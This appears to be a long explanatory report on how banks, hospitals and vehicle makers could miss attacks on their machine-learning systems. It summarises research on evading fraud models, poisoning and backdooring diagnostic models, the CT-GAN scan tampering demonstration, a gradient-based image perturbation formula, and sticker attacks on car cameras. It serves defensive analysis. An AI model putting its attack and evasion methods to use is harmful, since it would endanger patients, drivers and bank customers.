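| Terminal | Automatic checks of the PIN, card status, balance and spending limit | Whether the payment passes |
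| Blocking rules | Simple rules refuse clearly suspicious payments | Usually not whether a refused payment was honest |
| Scoring rules | Rules written by investigators score each authorised payment | A score |
| Model | A trained model estimates the probability of fraud | A second score |
| Investigators | Staff contact the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments | A reliable label, but for few payments |
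| Cardholder | Disputes the payment or does nothing | A late label, or none |

Both kinds of score use the card's history, such as its average spending and the place of its last purchase. This system calculates them only after the bank has authorised the payment, so an alert can prevent the next fraud on a card but not the first. Other systems use the score to refuse the payment. If the cardholder disputes a payment, the bank may reverse it through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's side.

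### Late and missing answers

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports label delays from a working system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. It took a week to ten days for a large majority to be blocked.

At that speed, if an attacker disguised one payment on each of 20 cards, the bank would have blocked about six of the cards a day later. The true number may be lower, because the measured delays presumably include frauds that the bank's own alerts uncovered, whereas a disguised payment raises no alert and goes undetected until the customer notices it.

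A bank can get other evidence of fraud before the label arrives. More than 90% of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so a bank could use it to reassess the first payment. Investigators also typically check all recent payments on a compromised card, so they may find a disguised payment if another one on the card raised an alarm. But if they have time for only 1,000 alerts a day, they won't check the payment ranked 1,001st until the customer reports it.

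Refused payments lead to no disputes. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, payments that fail the blocking rules don't even enter the database the model learns from.

This makes the catch rate uncertain. Suppose a bank's rules block 500 payments in a day, its investigators confirm 300 frauds, and customers later report another 200. If all the blocked payments were fraudulent, the bank caught 800 frauds out of 1,000, or 80%. If they were all legitimate, it caught 300 out of 500, or 60%. That 20-point range is much larger than the two-point fall in the earlier example of an attack. The bank could reduce this uncertainty by phoning a random sample of the customers whose payments it blocked.

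### Training on missed fraud

After a set period, perhaps a month, the bank labels every undisputed payment as genuine and adds it to the training data. Nearly all of these labels are right, because fraud is rare. But a fraud that both the bank and the cardholder missed is also labelled genuine.

Suppose that 100 honest payments and 100 frauds share a pattern, such as small purchases at a new online shop, and that nobody notices 40 of the frauds. The training data would then label 140 of the payments as genuine and 60 as fraud, so the fraud rate would appear to be 30% instead of 50%. If the bank investigates payments that score above 0.4, a model trained on these labels would not flag the pattern, although one trained on the correct labels would. Investigators would then see fewer of these payments, and the bank would rely more on customers' disputes to find the fraud.

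In a 2021–22 master's thesis on poisoning bank fraud detectors, Ventura describes an attacker who crafts fraudulent payments that enter the training set if the bank mistakes them for legitimate ones. Ordinary frauds that customers overlook have the same effect unintentionally, so the bank can't tell from a wrong label whether somebody was trying to poison its model.

### Experiments on evading fraud models

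Evading a fraud model differs from altering an image. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a gap in research and practice over how to apply image-processing techniques to other fields. One difficulty is that a fraudster can't choose the history that the model compares a payment with. But the payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, because investigators examine so few payments.

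*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested six detectors on about 470,000 real, legitimate online banking transactions from 2014–15, to which the researchers added artificial frauds. They assumed four levels of attacker knowledge about the detector, from none to complete. Even the least informed attacker had a set of older bank transactions and a month of each victim's payment history, which malware on the victim's device could supply. In the experiment, the older transactions came from the same banking group, so this attacker knew more than the paper's term "black box" suggests.

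The table shows results for that attacker when he tried to make 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts. The simulated bank flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions. The second column gives the share of artificial frauds that each detector missed in ordinary testing.

| Detector | Frauds missed in ordinary testing | Frauds missed under attack | Victims with at least one fraud flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
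| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 3.8% | 63% | 93% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 6.4% | 80% | 69% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 10.3% | 54% | 100% |
| Banksealer (in use at the partner bank) | 88.5% | 95% | 6% |

Banksealer, the real bank's system in the last row, missed most of the frauds even in ordinary testing, partly because the researchers kept the bank's settings instead of tuning it as they did the others. Its result therefore doesn't show that the attack defeated it. The random forest is a better example of the attack's effect, since the share of frauds it missed rose from about 4% to 63%.

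The random forest still flagged at least one payment for 93% of victims. An investigator who followed up that alert might well find the rest, although some of the money could already be gone.

Extra knowledge made little difference until the attacker knew everything, when all the frauds he carried out evaded every detector. The paper's abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the results include rates as low as 45%.

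An attacker who must obtain each victim's payment history can target only a limited number of people. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack without that requirement. The attacker has card details but doesn't know the model's parameters or the history of the card and the terminal. He uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Every trial is an attempted fraud, and he can lose the card if the bank refuses the payment.

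In simulated card payments, a neural network missed 80% of the first 300 frauds and 97% of the first 4,000. A random forest missed only 24% and 28%. In ordinary testing, however, the neural network caught 81% of frauds and the random forest 82%, so a bank that compared them on its performance dashboard would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

The random forest did much worse on real card payments from 2013, where between 64% and 91% of the attacker's first 4,000 attempts succeeded, depending on the test. The columns in that dataset had lost their original meaning, so the researchers decided at random which ones the attacker could control or know. In all their tests of card fraud, they used equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, and the simulated bank had no investigators and did not retrain its model during the attack. A real bank might stop the attacker long before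 the 4,000th attempt.

### Telling a probe from drift

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for changes in both customers' habits and fraudsters' strategies. The bank responds to both by retraining the model, usually once a day, and investigators add rules against new kinds of fraud. This is practical, because the bank needs to catch new fraud whatever caused it. But engineers may then record a successful evasion as drift without investigating further.

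A fraudster probing the model would leave a series of related attempts, perhaps with a device or merchant in common, in which the amount or timing changes after refusals. A single payment is unlikely to reveal this. The overall pattern of fraud can change for other reasons, such as fraudsters moving to a new type of shop because the old one improved its checks.

The 2025 experiment suggests how much evidence an attack might leave. Of the first 300 attempts, the neural network refused about 60 and the random forest refused 228. A bank that discards refused payments, or stores them where the fraud team doesn't look, would lose the most useful part of this record.

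The attacker's success rate may also rise as he learns. In an easier test, where he controlled every feature of the payment, his success rate against the random forest was 37% over the first 1,000 attempts and 75% over the first 4,000, so about 88% of the last 3,000 succeeded ((3,000 − 370)/3,000). A change in customers' habits would not normally produce a series of linked payments whose success rate steadily rises. But the bank would have to connect payments made with many different cards to notice the rise, which is the aim of query-pattern detection.

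Lunghi and colleagues also cite evidence that most fraudsters ignore a cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a newly stolen card. A run of frauds that closely matched each victim's habits would therefore be unusual. None of these signs is conclusive, because an honest customer may retry a refused payment with a smaller amount, and a gang may repeat a trick in several shops without knowing that the bank uses a model.

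Even if the bank eventually finds every disguised payment, it may never record an attack on its model. Investigators label a payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and the bank blocks the card and deals with the customer's claim. None of this requires finding out why the model gave the payment a low score. Investigating the cause would take time and probably wouldn't recover the money, so the bank records the loss as card fraud. That may be one reason why none of the five attacks participants described to Grosse and colleagues concerned payments.

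### What financial firms know about their AI

To know how easily someone could evade its fraud model, a bank needs to understand the model or be able to test it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A third of the firms used AI for fraud detection. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, while 34% said they had a complete one. The regulators attribute this largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses.

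Of the firms using AI, 88% tracked their models' performance with measures such as accuracy and recall, and 72% tracked "robustness and stability". The second category might include resistance to attack, but a firm could also have chosen it if it only checked that its model's scores stayed steady from month to month. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. This family of methods includes XGBoost, which let through 80% of the attacker's frauds in the 2020 experiment.

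The regulators published a successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems, and 53% of those firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Of the firms completing the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide policy or similar document on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

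The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays further results from the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. A bank in that position may not know whether its fraud model would behave more like the neural network or the random forest in the 2025 experiment.

These results are indirect evidence about fraud models. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey, and firms reported on themselves. The regulators also warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. The findings suggest that many firms depend on suppliers to tell them about weaknesses, but they don't show that half of UK banks fail to monitor their fraud models.

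### Are fraud teams better prepared than others?

Several practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed couldn't see why anyone would attack their models, but a fraud team already expects its opponents to adapt. It also has several layers of control, investigators who can write a new rule without waiting for the model to change, and customers who report many of the frauds that get through. It can stop the losses without proving that somebody probed the model.

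Sharma, a researcher at PayPal, covered evasion and poisoning attacks on models, and defences against them, in a 2020 conference talk, *Generating Adversarial Examples & Defense Methods For Online Fraud Detection*. The talk shows that at least one large payment company's fraud researchers knew about these attacks by 2020, but not whether PayPal monitored its own models for them.

Experience with fraud gives a bank a real but limited advantage. Scoring rules can catch only strategies that investigators have already discovered. After the bank blocks a stolen card, the attacker can still use what he has learned about the model on the next card, until retraining or a new rule makes that knowledge obsolete. A bank with experience of fraud may also still lack a plan for protecting its models. The Global Risk Institute quotes a bank from Microsoft's 2020 interviews that wanted to protect the client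 and employee data used in its models but had no plan for doing so.

A fraud team is probably best prepared for evasion, because customers lose money and complain. Model extraction and membership inference may not lead to a disputed payment, so the team may have no case to investigate.

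## What can a hospital fail to see when a diagnostic model is attacked?

A bank's customer may report missing money within days, but a patient whose tumour went unreported may not find out for months or years. By then the hospital may be unable to tell whether somebody altered the scan, tampered with the model or did neither. Radiologists usually look at the scan too, but in experiments they often missed altered images and sometimes followed a computer's wrong advice.

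### From the scanner to the radiologist

In a typical hospital, the workstation that controls a CT scanner sends each scan over the internal network to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores it for the diagnostic model and the radiologist to retrieve. The last column of the table is inferred from who usually runs each part, so individual hospitals will differ.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Who would probably hold a log |
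|---|---|---|
| Scanner workstation | The scan, before anyone else receives it | Scanner maker or imaging department |
| Internal network | The scan on its way to the archive | Hospital IT department |
| Image archive | Any stored scan | Hospital IT department or archive supplier |
| Diagnostic model | Training data, parameters or results | Model supplier, perhaps also the hospital |
| Radiologist's workstation | The scan or result on the screen | Hospital IT department |

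In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the network stage of the attack at a real hospital, with its permission. They waited one night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within ten minutes it had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

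The device passed traffic along and had no network identity of its own, so login records would not have revealed it. A scan altered at this point would reach the archive, the model and the radiologist in the same altered form, so an investigator who later compared the model's input with the archived scan would find that they matched.

A digital signature made by the scanner would expose the change. The signature is a code calculated from the file with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The standard format for medical images already allowed for signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an archive use them. An archive supplier with over 2,000 installations told them its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic either, because doing so was "not common practice". Some hospitals may have improved since then.

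### A model from an outside supplier

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024 (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Most hospitals will find it easier to buy a diagnostic model than to build one, because building one would require thousands of labelled scans, specialist staff and evidence that the model works.

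A hospital may learn little about the diagnostic model it buys. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of devices cleared up to July 2023. For most devices, neither the summary nor a published article described the design and timing of the supporting study, and only 6.1% reported safety risks. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to keep a model's parameters and training data secret, which makes the model harder to copy but prevents the hospital from checking it for a backdoor.

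When a model misses a tumour, the evidence about the cause is split between the supplier and the hospital, as it is when a bank buys its fraud model. The supplier has the training data, the version history and perhaps the scores, while the hospital has the scan, the login records and, much later, the biopsy result. A supplier with many customers could notice that one hospital's scores had become unusual, but it would not know whether the hospital had bought a new scanner or somebody was altering images. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that privacy law can make it harder to combine the two sets of records.

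A contract could require the supplier to log every input and result and share the logs after an incident, but the hospital may have to negotiate this with several companies. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT scan read by three AI tools. One writes its findings into the archive, another posts a score to its own worklist, and the third needs a separate login.

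### Who would gain from fooling a diagnostic model?

American hospitals and doctors bill insurers using codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and some choose codes that pay more than the case justifies. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A dishonest clinic could then alter its own images so that the algorithm confirmed a more profitable diagnosis.

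Such a clinic would not have to break into any system, because it takes and submits the images itself. The clinic that profited from the attack would also hold the best evidence of it, the only unaltered copies. Sending in another patient's scan would be simpler but riskier. X-rays and retinal photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier images, whereas a slightly altered image of the right patient would still match.

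Drug trials create a similar motive, because regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works. The researchers cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval.

To test whether such attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three models. These looked for eye damage from diabetes in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. One of their attacks changes the image x in repeated steps:

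x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + ε × sign(∇L(x_t))].

L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attack uses the gradient of L, ∇L, to change every pixel's brightness by a small amount ε in the direction that makes the answer worse. Π then keeps each pixel within a set distance of its original value. If the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255, a pixel that started at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. The attacks were highly successful against all three models, whether or not the attacker knew the model's parameters.

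Radiographers position patients in standard ways, which helps an attacker. An altered X-ray does not have to work from several angles and in changing light, as a sticker on a road sign does. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases, so if an attacker alters only those images, a reviewer has no clear correct answer to compare with the model's.

The experiments showed that the attacks were technically possible in 2018, but the proposed motive, inflating bills, was partly a forecast. If an insurer pays according to the codes alone, a clinic can inflate its bills without fooling any model.

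### Poisoned training data

A staff member who contributes scans to a training set could poison a model without exceeding their permissions. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, with success rates typically of 60% or more. They describe a hypothetical insider who adds 250 images to a set of a million, or 0.025%. The resulting model misses early lung cancers in particular groups of patients, and the hospital mistakes this for the familiar problem of a model that works less well for some groups.

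They also argue that a larger training set gives no protection, because the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their proportion. The study they cite for this appears in their list of work on language models, so the result may not hold for models that read scans. Their estimate that a hospital would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning is also a projection, because none of their scenarios describes a real incident.

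Some newer medical models need very few of the buyer's own scans. A supplier trains a large "foundation model" on many images, and somebody else adapts it to a particular task. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors introduced during this adaptation, using six collections of X-rays and tissue images. The researchers adapt each model with 32 images per class and poison 5% of them, which is about three of the 64 images in a two-class task. The trigger combines faint noise with a small patch in the bottom-left corner, where a viewer might mistake it for a label.

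If the poisoning happens at the supplier, every hospital that buys the model gets the backdoor, and none of them has a log of how it got there. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes publicly available software for detecting backdoors as scarce for healthcare security teams.

### Can radiologists recognise an altered scan?

What a hospital can miss depends on what the attacker has changed. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hidden noise, which misleads the model but leaves the visible anatomy alone, from changes to the anatomy itself. A radiologist can still see a tumour through hidden noise and overrule the model, but if the attacker has erased the tumour, the scan looks healthy to the radiologist and the model also classifies it as healthy.

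A recent experiment supports the first half of this argument. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw X-rays until a classifier got them wrong. They measured performance by the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one lung condition, the best classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.39. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, so an independent reader could have corrected most of the errors. When the classifier had to recognise many diseases, the reading stayed the same for only 73.8%, which suggests that the attack sometimes changed the visible disease as well. The evaluation apparently relied on a single clinician.

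Mirsky and colleagues tested software that adds cancers to CT scans or removes them. It cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks the middle and fills it in to match the surrounding tissue. They trained the version that adds cancers on examples of cancer, and the version that removes them on scans with only tiny, harmless nodules. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. After being warned about the tampering, they examined 20 more, half of them altered.

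Later studies asked radiologists to recognise fakes of other kinds. Zhou and colleagues added or removed signs of cancer in mammograms. Two studies from 2026 used entirely synthetic X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America described one in its press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues reported the other in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*.

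| Study | Radiologists | What they knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | 3 | Nothing about tampering | Misdiagnosed 99% of patients with added cancers and 94% with removed ones |
| Mirsky and colleagues | 3 | Some scans were altered | Misdiagnosed 60% and 87% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | They had to judge whether images were real | Recognised 29–71% of fakes |
| RSNA | 17 | Nothing about fakes | 41% noticed them unprompted |
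| RSNA | 17 | Some images were fake | Classified 75% of images correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | They had to judge whether images were real | Recognised 45% of fakes and 92% of real images |

The 41% is probably a share of radiologists (7 of 17), not of images. The 2019 figures from after the warning come from only five scans with added cancers and five with removed ones. Mirsky and colleagues also give 70% and 90% for this test, apparently because those averages include an AI model that misread every altered scan. Their detailed results for the first test are also a little less striking, as radiologists missed 81 of 90 removed cancers, or 90%.

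Crude tampering is easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, a radiologist who knew what to look for identified all ten but also called three genuine scans fake. Training may not help much. After Zhou and colleagues showed five radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered mammograms, two became significantly worse at recognising real ones.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and ten are fake. At the rates Wang and colleagues found, its radiologists would flag four or five of the fakes and about 7,600 genuine images. The hospital could not investigate that many, and radiologists who were not looking for fakes would probably flag fewer images of both kinds.

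These experiments also removed some of the context a radiologist normally has. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier scans and clinical notes can expose an image that doesn't belong to the patient. This context should help more against wholly synthetic X-rays than against a real scan with one small change.

### Can clinicians catch a model's wrong answer?

A wrong answer from the model can mislead the person reading a scan, even when the scan is genuine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced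 readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy by 9.6. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee doctors in breast imaging. When they categorised an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

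There is also evidence that clinicians can be good at catching a model's errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI rather than a person. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) found that cardiologists usually spotted the model's invented findings, some of which they could check against the patient's records.

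All these studies tested ordinary or simulated errors, but an attacker could concentrate on borderline cases where a wrong answer looks reasonable. A clinician who overrules the model protects the patient but may not realise there was an attack. Models make mistakes every day, so the clinician will probably correct the report and move on to the next scan.

### How would a hospital record the error?

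Suppose a patient returns a year later with advanced lung cancer, and a doctor re-examines the earlier scan. The table shows what the doctor would probably conclude.

| What the attacker did | What the doctor finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the tumour from the scan | No tumour | The cancer grew later |
| Added noise that misled the model | A visible tumour and a wrong result | The model erred, and the radiologist overlooked it |
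| Poisoned the training data | A visible tumour, perhaps with similar errors in other patients | The model is biased or out of date |

In the first case there may be no error to report. In the others, the hospital has an ordinary explanation and little reason to look for an attacker.

Reports to regulators are unlikely to correct the mistake. MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, sorts reports into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and none of these categories shows whether someone caused the problem deliberately. Reports also carry more detailed problem codes, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) used a scheme with 27 main categories, one of them for software.

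Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, of which 91% were filed as malfunctions. Every report omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted its date, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting it was a health professional. An analyst could not use these reports to find a cluster of errors at one hospital. Most of them were about two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, so they contain little about models that read scans.

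In one report, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis and later had serious chest pain. Nothing suggests an attack, but an altered scan could have led to much the same report. Each report also includes a written description, where a hospital could mention suspected tampering. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (2012) looked for security problems by searching the FDA's recall notices for the words "security" and "privacy". That method finds a security problem only if somebody has already recognised it as one.

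### Is ransomware the more urgent threat?

A hospital could reasonably say it has more pressing problems. The 2023 search of six incident collections found no confirmed malicious attack on a diagnostic model. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) counts 18 FDA notices about security flaws in medical devices and related systems between June 2013 and January 2025, and the FDA had no reports of resulting injuries or deaths. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can stop appointments and surgery across a whole hospital, so an extortionist who can use it has little need to alter scans.

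As with banks, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, whereas a hospital is certain to notice the disruption from ransomware. A hospital that can tackle only one of these threats should probably choose ransomware. Some of that work, such as updating software and restricting access to the archive, also makes scans harder to alter. It would not remove a backdoor from a supplier's model or stop an employee from tampering with images they are allowed to handle.

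An attacker could also combine the two threats. Mirsky and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Backups made before the tampering would help with older scans, but not with scans altered on their way to the archive. Without signatures from the scanner, the hospital might be unable to tell how many scans the attacker had altered, if any.

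## What can a vehicle maker fail to see when a driving system is attacked?

An attacker usually has to get into a hospital's network or already work there to alter a scan, but may only need to put a sticker on a road sign to mislead a car. The maker can often find out afterwards what the car did, but may not have kept the images that would show why.

### From the camera to the brakes

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) divides a standard driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control, with each stage using the output of the one before. If the perception software reads "35" on a speed limit sign, the planning software chooses a speed and the control software operates the motor and brakes to reach it. If the perception software misreads the same sign as 85, the planning software can work exactly as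 designed and still choose a dangerous speed.

The computers in a car exchange messages over an internal network. An intrusion detector looks for abnormal messages, such as a diagnostic command that arrives while the car is moving. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) proposes ways to detect attacks that use UDS, the protocol workshops use to diagnose faults. Detectors in the vehicle report suspicious events to a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), which combines them with outside information about new threats. The researchers have not yet tested their proposals on real vehicles.

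A message based on a misread sign could easily pass such a detector. The message "speed limit 85" comes from the right computer, at the right time and in the right format. Its content is wrong but plausible, because at least one American road has an 85 mph limit.

Makers still have good reason to watch the network, because an attacker who controls a vehicle remotely does not need to fool a model. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU's cyber security authorities, warns that hackers could gain such control, and lists communication and back-end systems among the most critical assets.

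### Two demonstrations on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers both breaking into a car and misleading its cameras. Researchers who had already broken into a Model S steered it with a wireless gamepad. Stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steer into the oncoming lane, and an image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the wipers.

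An intrusion detector might have noticed the break-in, but the stickers and the television reached the car's network only through its own camera. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad attack before receiving the research. It did not consider the lane result a real-world concern, because drivers can override Autopilot and should always be ready to. It also said it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against sticker attacks than against break-ins, because a driver who corrected the steering might never have reported it.

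In 2020, the security company McAfee described tests on two 2016 Teslas with an older camera system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. A small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera read the limit as 85 mph. Many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. With cruise control on, a Tesla began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

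The car accelerated only if the driver switched on an early version of the cruise control in a particular way. In McAfee's very limited tests, a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to make the mistake. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced plans to fix the older system. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes one of the researchers, Povolny, who thought attackers were unlikely to try this before cars became truly autonomous.

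Both demonstrations therefore showed that physical attacks could affect cars people had bought, but an attentive driver could have prevented the harm. By correcting the car, the driver would also have hidden the attack from the maker. A log of the McAfee test might record a speed limit of 85, some acceleration and then braking, much like the log of an ordinary misreading that the driver noticed.

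### Do the attacks work on other cars?

The best evidence comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. They developed each attack on two publicly available machine-learning models, without access to the cars' own software. Some cars recognised only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model.

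Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both in all three attempts. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack developed on one academic model was tried on another.

Three attempts are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of tests (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The researchers drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes every sale by five brands, one of which they did not test. Without that brand, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, even if all the cars from each remaining brand used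 the same system.

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory helps explain the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past the place where it had stood. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas the car has to detect a false sign only once for that attack to work.

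Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign is pⁿ, and the chance of making the car accept a false one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five chances and p = 0.5, these are about 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

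| Year of the original attack | Average success across distances | Success once memory is included |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had a memory. The researchers could not inspect the cars' software to find out why.

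The road tests also covered only hidden signs, so the low figure of 6.67% gives little reassurance about false signs. By the researchers' calculation, the 2019 paper's false-sign attack succeeded 87.6% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 64.2% of the time on average against other models.

A false sign could appear in a log of detected signs, where an engineer might later notice it. The log would have no entry for a hidden sign, so the engineer would need a map or a stored image to know that anything was missing.

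### How do researchers rank the risks?

Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers and assessed attacks by exposure (roughly, how open a system is to an attack) and severity (roughly, how much harm would follow). An attack that could cause a crash may therefore deserve less attention than a milder one if hardly anyone could carry it out. Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic security evaluations, including studies of whole systems instead of single models. The NDSS study supports this, because the attacks it tested looked much stronger against a model than against a car.

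*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) grades threats on four levels, according to where they have been shown. At level I, researchers have shown the weakness in a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as recognising faces. At level II, the task is relevant to driving. At level III, they have shown the weakness in a vehicle or a similar test system, and at level IV, a case has been reported on the road. Four of the five evasion attacks it selected from research papers had reached only level II. The real incidents it lists were probably accidents.

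Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, ranked eight categories of attack by how likely people are to use them in real life. The most likely were printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers, which is plausible because all three are cheap and need no access to the car. But the ranking covers attacks that researchers reported between 2017 and 2023, so it is a judgement about what criminals might do, not a count of actual crimes.

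Pavlitska and colleagues rate the risk of an attack by combining its impact with its feasibility. They rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high risk, because it could cause a crash and the attacker only has to get close enough to attach it. They rate inserting an implausible object, such as a floating pedestrian, as less feasible because it is "detectable if monitored". That feasibility rating would be too low for a maker that does not monitor perception.

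### What does a vehicle record?

*Mutual Benefit* (2024) distinguishes sensor data, such as camera images, from logs of events and the vehicle's state. The logs can include speed, steering angle, braking and when a human driver took over. The logs show what the car did, but an investigator may need the sensor data to learn what the car was reacting to.

A crash recorder stores even less. In the United States, the standard has been two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, extends this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, which raises the total for each measurement from 10 readings to 200. Under a later rule in the Federal Register (2026), makers will phase in the change over four years from September 2028.

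At 30 mph, a car covers about 67 metres in five seconds and 268 metres in 20, so the longer recording is more likely to include the moment the car passed an altered sign. But it would show the sign only if the maker also stored images.

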